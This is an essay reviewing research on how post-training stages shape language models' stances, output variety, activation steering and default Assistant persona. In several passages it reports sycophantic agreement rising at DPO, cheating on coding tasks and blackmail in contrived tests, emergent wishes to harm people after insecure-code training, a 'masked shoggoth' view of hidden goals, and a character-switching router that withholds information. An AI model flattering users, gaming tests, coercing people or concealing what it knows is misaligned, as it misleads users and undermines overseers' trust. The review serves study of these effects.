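*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of how leading questions sway models, tested four open pipelines. OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tülu 3 8B have public checkpoints for the base model, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has them only for the base model and reinforcement learning.

The difference between two neighbouring checkpoints reflects everything the developer did between them, including the algorithm, the data and the amount of training. For example, OLMo 3's DPO data include 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, wrote the rejected one, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). If OLMo's opinions change at this stage, the DPO algorithm may be responsible, or OLMo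 may have learned to write more like the larger Qwen model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) calls such comparisons observational for this reason. In its own test of OLMo 2, failures to recall information from the prompt fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 during SFT and hardly changed afterwards, which shows when the change happened but not what caused it.

Each stage also starts from the model the previous stage produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) deals with this by comparing five sequences: SFT alone; SFT then DPO; SFT then GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm; and SFT followed by both, in either order. Every stage before the last normally uses balanced data, so the model usually enters the final stage without a strong preference for either side. Designs like this require researchers to train the models themselves, which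 also lets them change the algorithm while keeping the data fixed.

### Tracking stance through SFT

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models and measured the stances the models expressed at many points during training. The models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. The 550 test questions cover 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, and come from PRISM, a collection of prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. One question is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

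At each checkpoint, the model wrote five free-text answers to every question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over the 50 questions on each topic. Two researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent.

They report two numbers for each stance. Drift magnitude is the change in the stance's average probability over a training stage, so a rise in support from 30 to 45 percent is a drift magnitude of 0.15. Drift time is the share of the stage that passes before the probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value.

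The SFT experiments used two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, and Alpaca contains instructions and responses generated by text-davinci-003. Neither was created to teach a position on immigration, but both changed how the smaller Llama model answered questions about it. Training on WildChat raised the model's neutral answers by 38 points, while training on Alpaca raised neutral answers by only 1 point and supportive answers by 15. These shifts resemble the data. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72 percent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive.

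The WildChat shift had a drift time of 0.09, or about 540 of roughly 6,000 updates. This is close to the first saved checkpoint, so the change may have happened even sooner. Part of the shift may be the model learning to answer questions at all, since a base model's stance can be hard to tell from noise. In a sample of WildChat's "neutral" examples, 62 percent were refusals and 38 percent were balanced discussions, so a model that moved toward neutrality may have learned mainly to decline to answer.

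### Preference training on ordinary data

The researchers continued from the SFT models with two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three algorithms: PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO (simple preference optimization) removes the starting model from the DPO loss and compares the average log probability per token of the two responses:

−log σ( β × [average log π(preferred) − average log π(rejected)] − γ )

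The margin γ sets how far ahead the preferred response should be. Once it is well past that margin, further training changes little.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training caused little or no drift, which fits some of their results better than others. With UltraFeedback, PPO raised support for abortion by 5 points, but SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 27 points and support for immigration by 18, slightly more than SFT on Alpaca had done for the smaller Llama model. Neutral answers fell by 5 to 24 points in all nine combinations of topic and algorithm that the paper tabulates for this dataset. Preference training moved stances less than SFT on WildChat did, but the changes were not negligible. The short drift times add little evidence for the paper's conclusion, because a stance that barely moves is within the margin of error of its peak almost from the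 start.

They attribute the small shifts to a low "value gap": the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets usually take similar stances and differ in tone, length or style. This weakens the training signal, because the DPO loss depends on the difference between the two responses' log probabilities. If both responses advise the person to stay near their parents, an update that makes "stay" more likely tends to raise both log probabilities, so the difference hardly changes. A reward model trained on such pairs likewise doesn't learn to score "stay" and "go" differently. When both stances receive equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the ratio between them that SFT produced.

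Even a few pairs whose responses differ in stance can matter. Suppose both responses take the same stance on the job question in 960 of 1,000 pairs, and in the other 40 annotators prefer "stay" 22 times and "go" 18 times. With a KL coefficient of 0.2, that 55–45 split would give a model that starts out evenly divided an optimum of 73 percent "stay", however many pairs agree in stance. But the 40 pairs supply a small part of the training signal, so in a run of limited length the model may never get near that optimum. A low value gap therefore explains slow movement better than it explains a permanent lack of movement.

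Preference data can also change behaviour that the pairs don't visibly concern. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that in OLMo 3 7B, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model agrees too readily with the user's claims, more than doubled at DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on only the pairs written by the two Qwen models raised the rate more than training on only the pairs judged by GPT. A model's answers to opinionated users can therefore change even when the two responses in each pair take similar stances.

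Evidence from a commercial system also points to SFT. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes applying only the SFT stage to the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models closely matched the production models on tests of alignment dilemmas, unnecessary refusals, unsafe responses and cheating on coding tasks. The team had not expected this and warns against assuming it holds for other model families. The tests concerned safety, so they don't show where Gemini's political or moral opinions come from.

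### The same preference pairs with three algorithms

To find out whether the data or the algorithms limited the drift, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large value gap between paired answers. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer each of 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF twice, once in favour of a position and once against it. They always labelled the supporting answer as preferred in one set of runs and the opposing answer as preferred in the other, so the same texts trained the model in opposite directions.

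The table averages their results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model over the 11 topics. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the probability of the stance the labels favoured.

| | After WildChat, trained to support | After WildChat, trained to oppose | After Alpaca, trained to support | After Alpaca, trained to oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 5 | 5 | 36 |
| DPO | 42 | 49 | 11 | 27 |
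| SimPO | 17 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

When the chosen and rejected responses express very different values, preference training can override what SFT taught. On abortion, DPO raised a mostly neutral WildChat model's support by 84 points or its opposition by 90 points, depending on which stance the labels favored. Dierking and colleagues' one-sided DPO runs also shifted the model's default stance almost completely.

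The differences between algorithms are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues say that PPO largely preserves the stances learned in SFT because its KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. The WildChat columns fit that description, but in the last column PPO moved the Alpaca model toward opposition more than DPO did. The Alpaca figures warrant some caution because the paper prints identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen on every topic, which is almost certainly a copying error. Still, whichever model the figures belong to, they show that PPO did not preserve its stances.

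The KL penalty is also a doubtful explanation for the WildChat runs. PPO had a KL coefficient of 0.05 and DPO had 0.1, and the smaller coefficient should allow more movement. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. The researchers chose settings that earlier work recommends for each method, so the comparison reflects common use of these algorithms but doesn't isolate the loss functions, even though the data was held constant. Their extra runs varied β and the SimPO margin but not the learning rate, which remains a possible cause of DPO's lead.

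They also conclude that DPO strengthens stances the SFT model already favours and moves the model only partway toward others. Qwen3 4B fits this fairly well after training on WildChat, with average shifts of 44 points toward support and 23 toward opposition. Llama, however, shifted slightly more toward opposition than toward support on average, so the starting stance doesn't reliably predict how far DPO will move a model.

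### Where variety disappears

Researchers tried to identify which training stage caused mode collapse, a loss of variety in a model's outputs, well before they traced changes in stances. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared two closed OpenAI models. It found more collapse in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained with supervised fine-tuning, than in text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. Outsiders could not check what else differed between the two models.

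In the workshop paper *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues trained their own series of models to measure the effect of each training step. They measured variety in next-token predictions separately from variety among finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. Which step appears to reduce diversity could therefore depend on the measure used.

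Later studies still disagreed about which stage reduces output diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, note that earlier work had attributed the loss to the reward step for creative tasks, DPO for storytelling and SFT for reasoning. They suspected that the training data explained the disagreement, and tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks.

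Olmo 3 has three post-training paths that start from the same base model. Think is trained to write out its reasoning, with SFT on about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct answers directly, and its SFT data come from a wider range of sources. Both then go through DPO and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO.

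For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and measured the average distance in meaning between them. For Think, they counted only the final answers, not the written reasoning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained.

| | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

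Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened during SFT, while a substantial part of Instruct's happened during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little variety left to remove in Think. They reason that when a model's answers are already alike, the preferred and rejected responses are also alike, so the updates are small. The argument about the value gap is similar, but it concerns stance instead of variety.

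SFT in the Instruct line started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, so its 62 percent is the net result of both stages. The first stage, on two teachers' answers, greatly reduced variety, and the second, on broader data, restored a median of 40 percent of what was missing. Both stages used the same cross-entropy loss, so their opposite effects are good evidence that the data matter more than the use of SFT itself. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) likewise found that fine-tuning on synthetic text from diverse sources can reduce this kind of collapse. However, the Olmo comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the Instruct data also dropped the reasoning traces and added new kinds of task.

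The two lines ended with similar amounts of variety. Karouzos and colleagues infer that data composition affects when and how sharply variety falls, but not how much remains at the end. But Instruct was built from Think's SFT model, which may partly explain the similarity. Preventing Think from writing out its reasoning didn't restore any variety, so the loss came from training, not the format of the answer.

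On average, reinforcement learning had small and opposite effects in the Think and Instruct lines. On a set of school maths problems, though, this one stage reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37 percent of the base model's. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found a similar narrowing in Tülu 3.1 on competition maths. After reinforcement learning, the model was more likely to solve a problem within 16 attempts but less likely to solve it within 256. RL-Zero kept most of its variety but solved only 50 to 61 percent of the school maths problems, compared with 93 percent for Think and 80 percent for Instruct.

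In maths, losing variety may also help, because some of the missing answers were wrong. Answers to questions about values can't be checked in this way. On PRISM prompts, Think lost 78 percent of the base model's variety, one of its largest drops. Yet according to a separate classifier, Think's answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether those contradictions reflect different viewpoints or incoherence. They also point out that a model can lose a perspective while its wording stays varied, or keep several perspectives while its answers sound alike.

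### Steering a model through its activations

Steerability, a third property, follows its own pattern across the stages, though the evidence is thin. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) tested whether changing a model's internal computation could change its answers to moral dilemmas. The method trains a small add-on using 800 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe the model as honest or dishonest. The add-on should make the model favour honesty when applied in one direction and dishonesty when applied in the other. The score rises when answers flip in the intended direction and falls when they flip in the wrong direction or on unrelated questions.

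In an appendix, Clark applied this to seven checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. The base model scored 0. The Instruct line scored 1.8 after SFT, 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 at the end of training. The Think line scored 4.2 after SFT, 1.2 after DPO and 6.4 at the end. The Instruct line became less steerable at each stage after SFT, but the Think line finished more steerable than it had been after SFT.

All of these scores are very low; Gemma 3 1B, the model on which Clark developed the method, scored 31.2. The OLMo checkpoints differ by at most 6.4 points, and results elsewhere in the paper typically vary by 5 to 7 points with the random seed alone. The drop at DPO is a little more credible because it appears in both lines, but the ranking of the checkpoints could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

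Clark suggests that safety training in the Instruct line adds filters that block changes of persona, while reasoning training preserves a more flexible internal structure, but the experiment did not test for such filters. A simpler possibility is that later checkpoints give more confident answers, which take a stronger push to flip, although the score is meant to adjust for confidence. Steering through activations also differs from in-context steerability. The base model's score of 0 shows only that this add-on failed on it, and a well-written prompt might still work.

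### Stance, spread and steerability change at different stages

SFT has the largest effect on stance when the data is ordinary, and on variety in both Olmo lines. This may be partly because of when it happens and how much data it uses. SFT turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions, so any measurement that depends on coherent answers will change at that stage. Think also had more than ten times as many SFT examples as DPO pairs. A developer who put preference training first, or used far more of it, might get a different result.

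Preference training can make a model's answers depend more on context, including what the user says, while leaving its unprompted opinions much as they were. Zhou and colleagues found that SFT changed persona effects unevenly, whereas DPO increased them by a nearly uniform factor. Agreement with users also rises at DPO in the OLMo 3 family. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, DPO increased the effect of a stance stated in the prompt on the model's agreement from 19 to 42 points, according to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*.

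Even within one model line, these properties can change separately. During DPO, Think's variety hardly changed, while its activation-steering score fell from 4.2 to 1.2. None of these studies measured stance, spread and in-context steerability together on the same checkpoints, so the apparent differences in timing could also come from differences in models, questions and data. A stronger test would train one base model on fixed data, save checkpoints often and ask each one the same questions with and without a persona.

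Developers who want to change a default may need to do more than delete the examples that express it from the SFT data. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind's Gemini team, reports that removing responses with an unwanted trait from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. The traits examined include expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. If opinions behave the same way, a default could survive the removal of every example that openly states it.

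## What the model's internal representations show about its default character

If a default can survive the removal of every training example that openly states it, it may depend on something broader, such as the kind of character the model plays. Survey answers can't show whether that character existed before post-training, so researchers have examined the models' internal representations. They found that much of what separates the Assistant from other characters is already present in base models. It is less clear whether the Assistant's opinions are also present there, because these studies mostly measured character traits and self-descriptions, not views on contested issues.

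### Activation directions

When a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, that later layers build on. A direction is a list of the same length that specifies how much to raise or lower each number. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* uses the term "persona vectors" for patterns of activity that control a model's character traits.

To find a direction for rudeness, a researcher prompts the model to write rude replies and polite ones, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts the polite average from the rude one. Anything the two sets share, such as their topics, cancels out. The researcher can then steer the model by adding the direction to its activations while it writes. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, write this step as

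h ← h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

where h is the activation at one layer, v is the direction, ‖v‖ is its length and μ is the average length of the model's activations at that layer. The coefficient c sets the size of the push as a fraction of a normal activation.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) in rude replies and (2, 6) in polite ones. The direction is the difference between these averages, (3, −4), which has length 5. If activations have an average length of 6 and c is 0.5, steering rescales the direction to length 3 and adds the result, (1.8, −2.4), to each activation. If the replies then become ruder, and adding a random direction of the same length doesn't have this effect, the direction influences rudeness. It may also influence other things, because if the rude replies were shorter, for example, the direction will include whatever makes replies short.

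### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* applied this method to 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions for each role, under five instructions to play it. A judge model discarded answers that didn't play the role, and the role's vector was the average activation over the rest. Each model also answered the questions as itself, to capture its default character.

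The researchers then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. The main one ran from bards, ghosts and bohemians to reviewers, analysts and consultants, and was almost the same in all three models. The default Assistant was nearly at the consultants' end of this direction, but well away from either end of the other main directions. The researchers define the Assistant Axis as the average default activation minus the average activation over all the roles that the model played fully.

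Steering a model's internal representations away from the Assistant makes it more likely to adopt another persona. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it described being born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Some prompts assign a persona likely to help with harmful requests. Without steering, these prompts drew harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same questions without a persona. Steering toward the Assistant reduced the rate substantially, usually without making the model refuse. For example, when steered, Llama played an eco-extremist who promotes violence but recommended boycotts instead of sabotage. This suggests that a stronger default character can make some positions harder to reach even when the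 prompt asks for them, though the test covered only harmful ones.

The default character also shifts during ordinary conversations. The researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but predicted little of the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). The model's character therefore seems to depend more on the latest message than on its position earlier in the conversation.

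### The axis in base models

To test whether the axis exists before post-training, the researchers extracted it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. Each base model completed prompts such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times per prompt at each steering strength.

Steering toward the Assistant produced more speakers in supportive professions, such as therapists and consultants, and more who called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. In both models, significantly fewer speakers described a spiritual or religious purpose. Gemma's speakers also became less extraverted and less anxious, while Llama's became less open and curious. The researchers conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an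 AI.

The drop in religious purpose is the result from this test that comes closest to a finding about values. It could mean that the Assistant character has a secular outlook, or it could reflect the change of profession, since consultants are less likely than preachers to mention God when describing their work.

In a second comparison, the researchers fed the post-trained Gemma's role-play answers to the base model and repeated the analysis. Each role's vector was almost identical in the two models (cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the base model was reading text that the post-trained model had written. Any good text predictor should represent a ghost's speech and a consultant's report differently, whether or not it would ever write like the Assistant. The steering test is more informative because the base models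 wrote their own completions.

### Persona directions during pre-training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for when such directions first appear during pre-training. They studied 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B and four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. The prompts described a character named Alex, who might intend to cause harm, and then put him in a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet. A judge model kept only coherent continuations that showed the intended trait.

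Usable directions appeared after about 0.22 percent of pre-training. They may exist earlier, since the method can't find them until a model can write coherent text. The traits developed at different speeds. Steering toward evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, but humour could barely be steered even at the end of pre-training. The earliest directions differed a good deal from the final ones (cosine similarity of about 0.3).

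Persona directions from the base checkpoints also steered the finished assistant, and those from later checkpoints generally had stronger effects. Moskvoretskii and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training keeps existing persona directions instead of creating new ones. The main results held in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data, though directions for evil from most of its pre-training had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

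The effects were fairly small. On a 100-point scale for evil, the base model's ordinary answers averaged between 1 and 2, and steering with directions from character descriptions added 7 to 22 points, depending on the test format. The increase varied so much between answers that steering must have changed some a lot and others hardly at all.

Post-training reduced how far these directions could push the model. The effect for impoliteness fell during SFT, while the effects for evil and sycophancy fell only at DPO. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe this as suppression, but they measure the steered score minus the unsteered score, a difference that also shrinks if the unsteered score rises. A separate study found that OLMo 3 7B's sycophantic agreement more than doubled at DPO, so steering toward sycophancy may have had less effect because the trait was already stronger.

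The study did not include opinions. Traits such as rudeness affect the tone of almost any text, so a model has many chances to learn them early. A position on immigration matters in far fewer documents and might develop later or have no single direction.

### The chat template and self-description

Chat models receive conversations in a template, a fixed layout whose special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Base models usually receive plain text. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested how much of a model's self-description depends on the template. He prompted eight pairs of base and post-trained models, none larger than 9 billion parameters, to talk about themselves. He gave the post-trained models each prompt both with and without the template.

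| | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that deny or limit the model's inner experience or abilities | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Answers that claim experience, such as "I feel" | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

In plain text, post-training raised the share of disclaimers by 24 percentage points, and the chat template added another 17. Post-training also nearly tripled claims of experience in plain text, but the template almost eliminated them. Comparing base models in plain text with chat models in their template would therefore show a drop from 5.5 to 1 percent and hide the increase from post-training.

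Maczan also extracted a direction for disclaimers from three of the post-trained models. Adding it raised the share of disclaimers by 21 points on average, and subtracting it lowered the share by about 16. Adding it without the template raised disclaimers to at least their level with the template. The evidence is weakest for Qwen 2.5 7B, because a random direction of the same length lowered the model's disclaimers by 25 points, while subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered them by only 10.

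The chat template matters in much larger models too. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programming notebook. They say that, outside chats, post-trained models usually write much as base models do.

Maczan's results are about self-description, so they don't show whether the template also changes opinions. Running opinion surveys under the same three conditions could test this.

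### Three accounts of an installed default

These results are relevant to three explanations of what post-training does. It may select a character that the base model could already play, make all answers less varied, or change how strongly a viewpoint in the prompt affects the answer. Invented figures for the job question illustrate how the three explanations differ in their predictions for personas.

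| | "Stay", no perspective stated | "Stay", told to put career first |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 20% |
| After selecting a new default character | 90% | 20% |
| After a general fall in variety | 77% | 2% |
| After weakening the link from viewpoint to answer | 90% | 85% |

The third row cubes the base model's odds on both prompts. In the last row, the model may still represent that the prompt puts career first, but this hardly affects its answer. More than one of these changes could occur in the same model.

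### Selecting a character

In the persona selection model, each post-training example is evidence that the Assistant is the sort of character who would give that reply. Marks and colleagues support this with experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also made it express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user's prompt explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it no longer suggested malice.

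This could explain how a model acquires opinions that its training data never state. Training on thousands of patient, considerate replies might make the Assistant resemble a certain kind of professional, and the model would then answer questions about immigration as such a person would.

Under this account, other characters remain available, and a prompt that describes the speaker in enough detail should bring them out. This fits well with the steering results in base models and with chat models' ability to argue for most positions when told to. It fits less well with Dierking and colleagues' finding that, after one-sided training, models picked the trained option even when the prompt stated the opposite principle.

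Marks and colleagues describe another result that is hard to explain if post-training changes only the Assistant, since it involves a coin flipped by the user. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user was flipping a coin to choose the model's task. On heads the model would solve a probability problem, and on tails it would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88 percent and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the task the Assistant prefers, while its base model usually gave each side about 50 percent.

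One explanation Marks and colleagues consider is "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits spread to everything the model writes. If opinions spread in the same way, a simulated survey respondent would lean toward the Assistant's views even with a detailed persona. Some internal features appear only after post-training, including ones related to refusal and to questions about the model's emotions. These new features made up less than 1 percent of the features in one study the researchers cite, but it is hard to tell how much they matter.

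Views differ on what lies behind the character. In the "operating system" view, the network only runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it. In the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. The "router" view falls between these two and holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses among characters.

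Marks and colleagues illustrate the router with a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Training the model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics might teach it to switch to Bob whenever they come up. Neither character would be lying, but the model as a whole would be withholding information. A model trained to appear neutral could similarly switch to a character who has no opinion on abortion, so its neutral answers would not reveal what its usual character would say. Marks and colleagues don't think the available evidence decides between these views.

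### A general fall in variety

A simpler explanation is that post-training concentrates probability on the answers that were already most likely. The model could still adopt personas, but each would give its most typical answer more often. This accounts for the exaggerated differences between simulated groups, and for Zhou and colleagues' finding that dividing a model's log odds by a single constant corrected most of its overconfidence.

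Greater concentration can look like a change of character. Suppose 12 percent of a model's replies are disclaimers with identical wording, and the other 88 percent are spread evenly over 100 wordings. Squaring every probability and rescaling so they sum to 1 raises the disclaimers' share to 65 percent. Disclaimers in a real model also use stock phrases, so concentration would raise their share in the same way. The rise in Maczan's table therefore doesn't by itself prove that post-training selected a new character.

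A general fall in variety probably explains much of the overconfidence, but not which position becomes the default. It also can't explain why different data move the same base model in different directions, as WildChat and Alpaca did in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, or why instruction tuning changed which personal attributes affected OLMo-3's answers.

### Changing the link between viewpoint and answer

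A model can also represent something without using it in its answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied this by testing whether models could tell if a person or an AI wrote a German text, since the correct answer is known. He tested six base models and their post-trained versions on chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. He used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, to separate human from AI text, and the models also gave their own judgments.

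The measure was d′, which is 0 for guessing and negative for judgments worse than guessing. Across models, the probes' median d′ was 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Many of the models' own judgments had a d′ close to zero or negative. Post-training lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56.

In two model families with checkpoints from each training stage, the change occurred during SFT. Laubrock then copied activations from one checkpoint into another. From the middle layers onward, this transferred the change only when the activations came from positions after the text, such as those in the question. In those layers, the checkpoints differed mainly in how they used their representations of the text.

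The loss of recognition in Dierking and colleagues' one-sided runs could mean that the model no longer represents the stated principle, or that it represents the principle but doesn't use it. Their recognition test required an answer, so it can't distinguish between the two. The quick recovery after recognition tuning fits the second explanation. Laubrock also found that a small amount of data can change the link between what a model represents and how it judges. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the models' judgments of newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but reversed their judgments of chat messages, where the clues to AI writing were different.

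Classifiers that only counted words separated the texts as well as the probes did, so a successful probe may detect surface clues rather than an understanding of authorship. A probe for viewpoints could likewise succeed just by detecting the phrase "equal standing" in the prompt. To rule this out, the probe would need to identify which option fits the principle on new topics and in new wording. If a probe could do this in the collapsed models, it would show that they had kept the information.

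The effect of post-training also depended on the task. For statements containing a negation, such as "not", the probes separated true from false almost perfectly, but several base models' answers barely reflected this distinction until post-training corrected them. The account therefore doesn't predict whether post-training will make a persona easier or harder to reach. It also doesn't explain why models often incorrectly identify which of two groups holds an opinion more strongly, since base models made that mistake about as often as post-trained ones.

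### What steering can establish about values

Steering tests cause and effect, which a probe cannot do. If adding a direction to the model's activations changes its answers and adding random directions of the same length does not, something in that direction affects what the model writes. When this works in a base model, that something was already there before post-training.

Steering with Maczan's direction raised disclaimers to about the level that the template produces, but this doesn't show that the model relies on the direction when nobody is steering it, because the template might produce disclaimers in another way. Strong steering can also damage a model. Maczan used a strength of 2, at which fewer than 1 percent of answers were incoherent. At a strength of 3 this rose to 15 percent, and at 6 nearly every answer was incoherent and none contained a disclaimer. Without a check for coherence,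 the result at 6 could be mistaken for complete removal of the trait.

A direction's label can also suggest more than the direction measures. In *The Assistant Axis*, angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a character is from the default, so two characters with opposite values can have the same position on it. The axis also combines being an AI, being helpful and avoiding harm, and steering along it changes all three together.

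Steering along a direction shows that it represents a political or moral stance only if the steering shifts answers to many differently worded questions the same way, in both multiple choice and free text, without changing factual answers. *AntiPaSTO* used nearly this test, but its steering had very small effects on OLMo 3.

The Assistant Axis allows a more direct test. Researchers could steer a base model toward the Assistant, give it the OpinionQA questions and compare its answers with the post-trained model's. If steering alone moved the base model as far left as post-training does, the political lean would probably come with the Assistant character. If the model became more helpful but its opinions stayed the same, the lean would have to come from something else in post-training.
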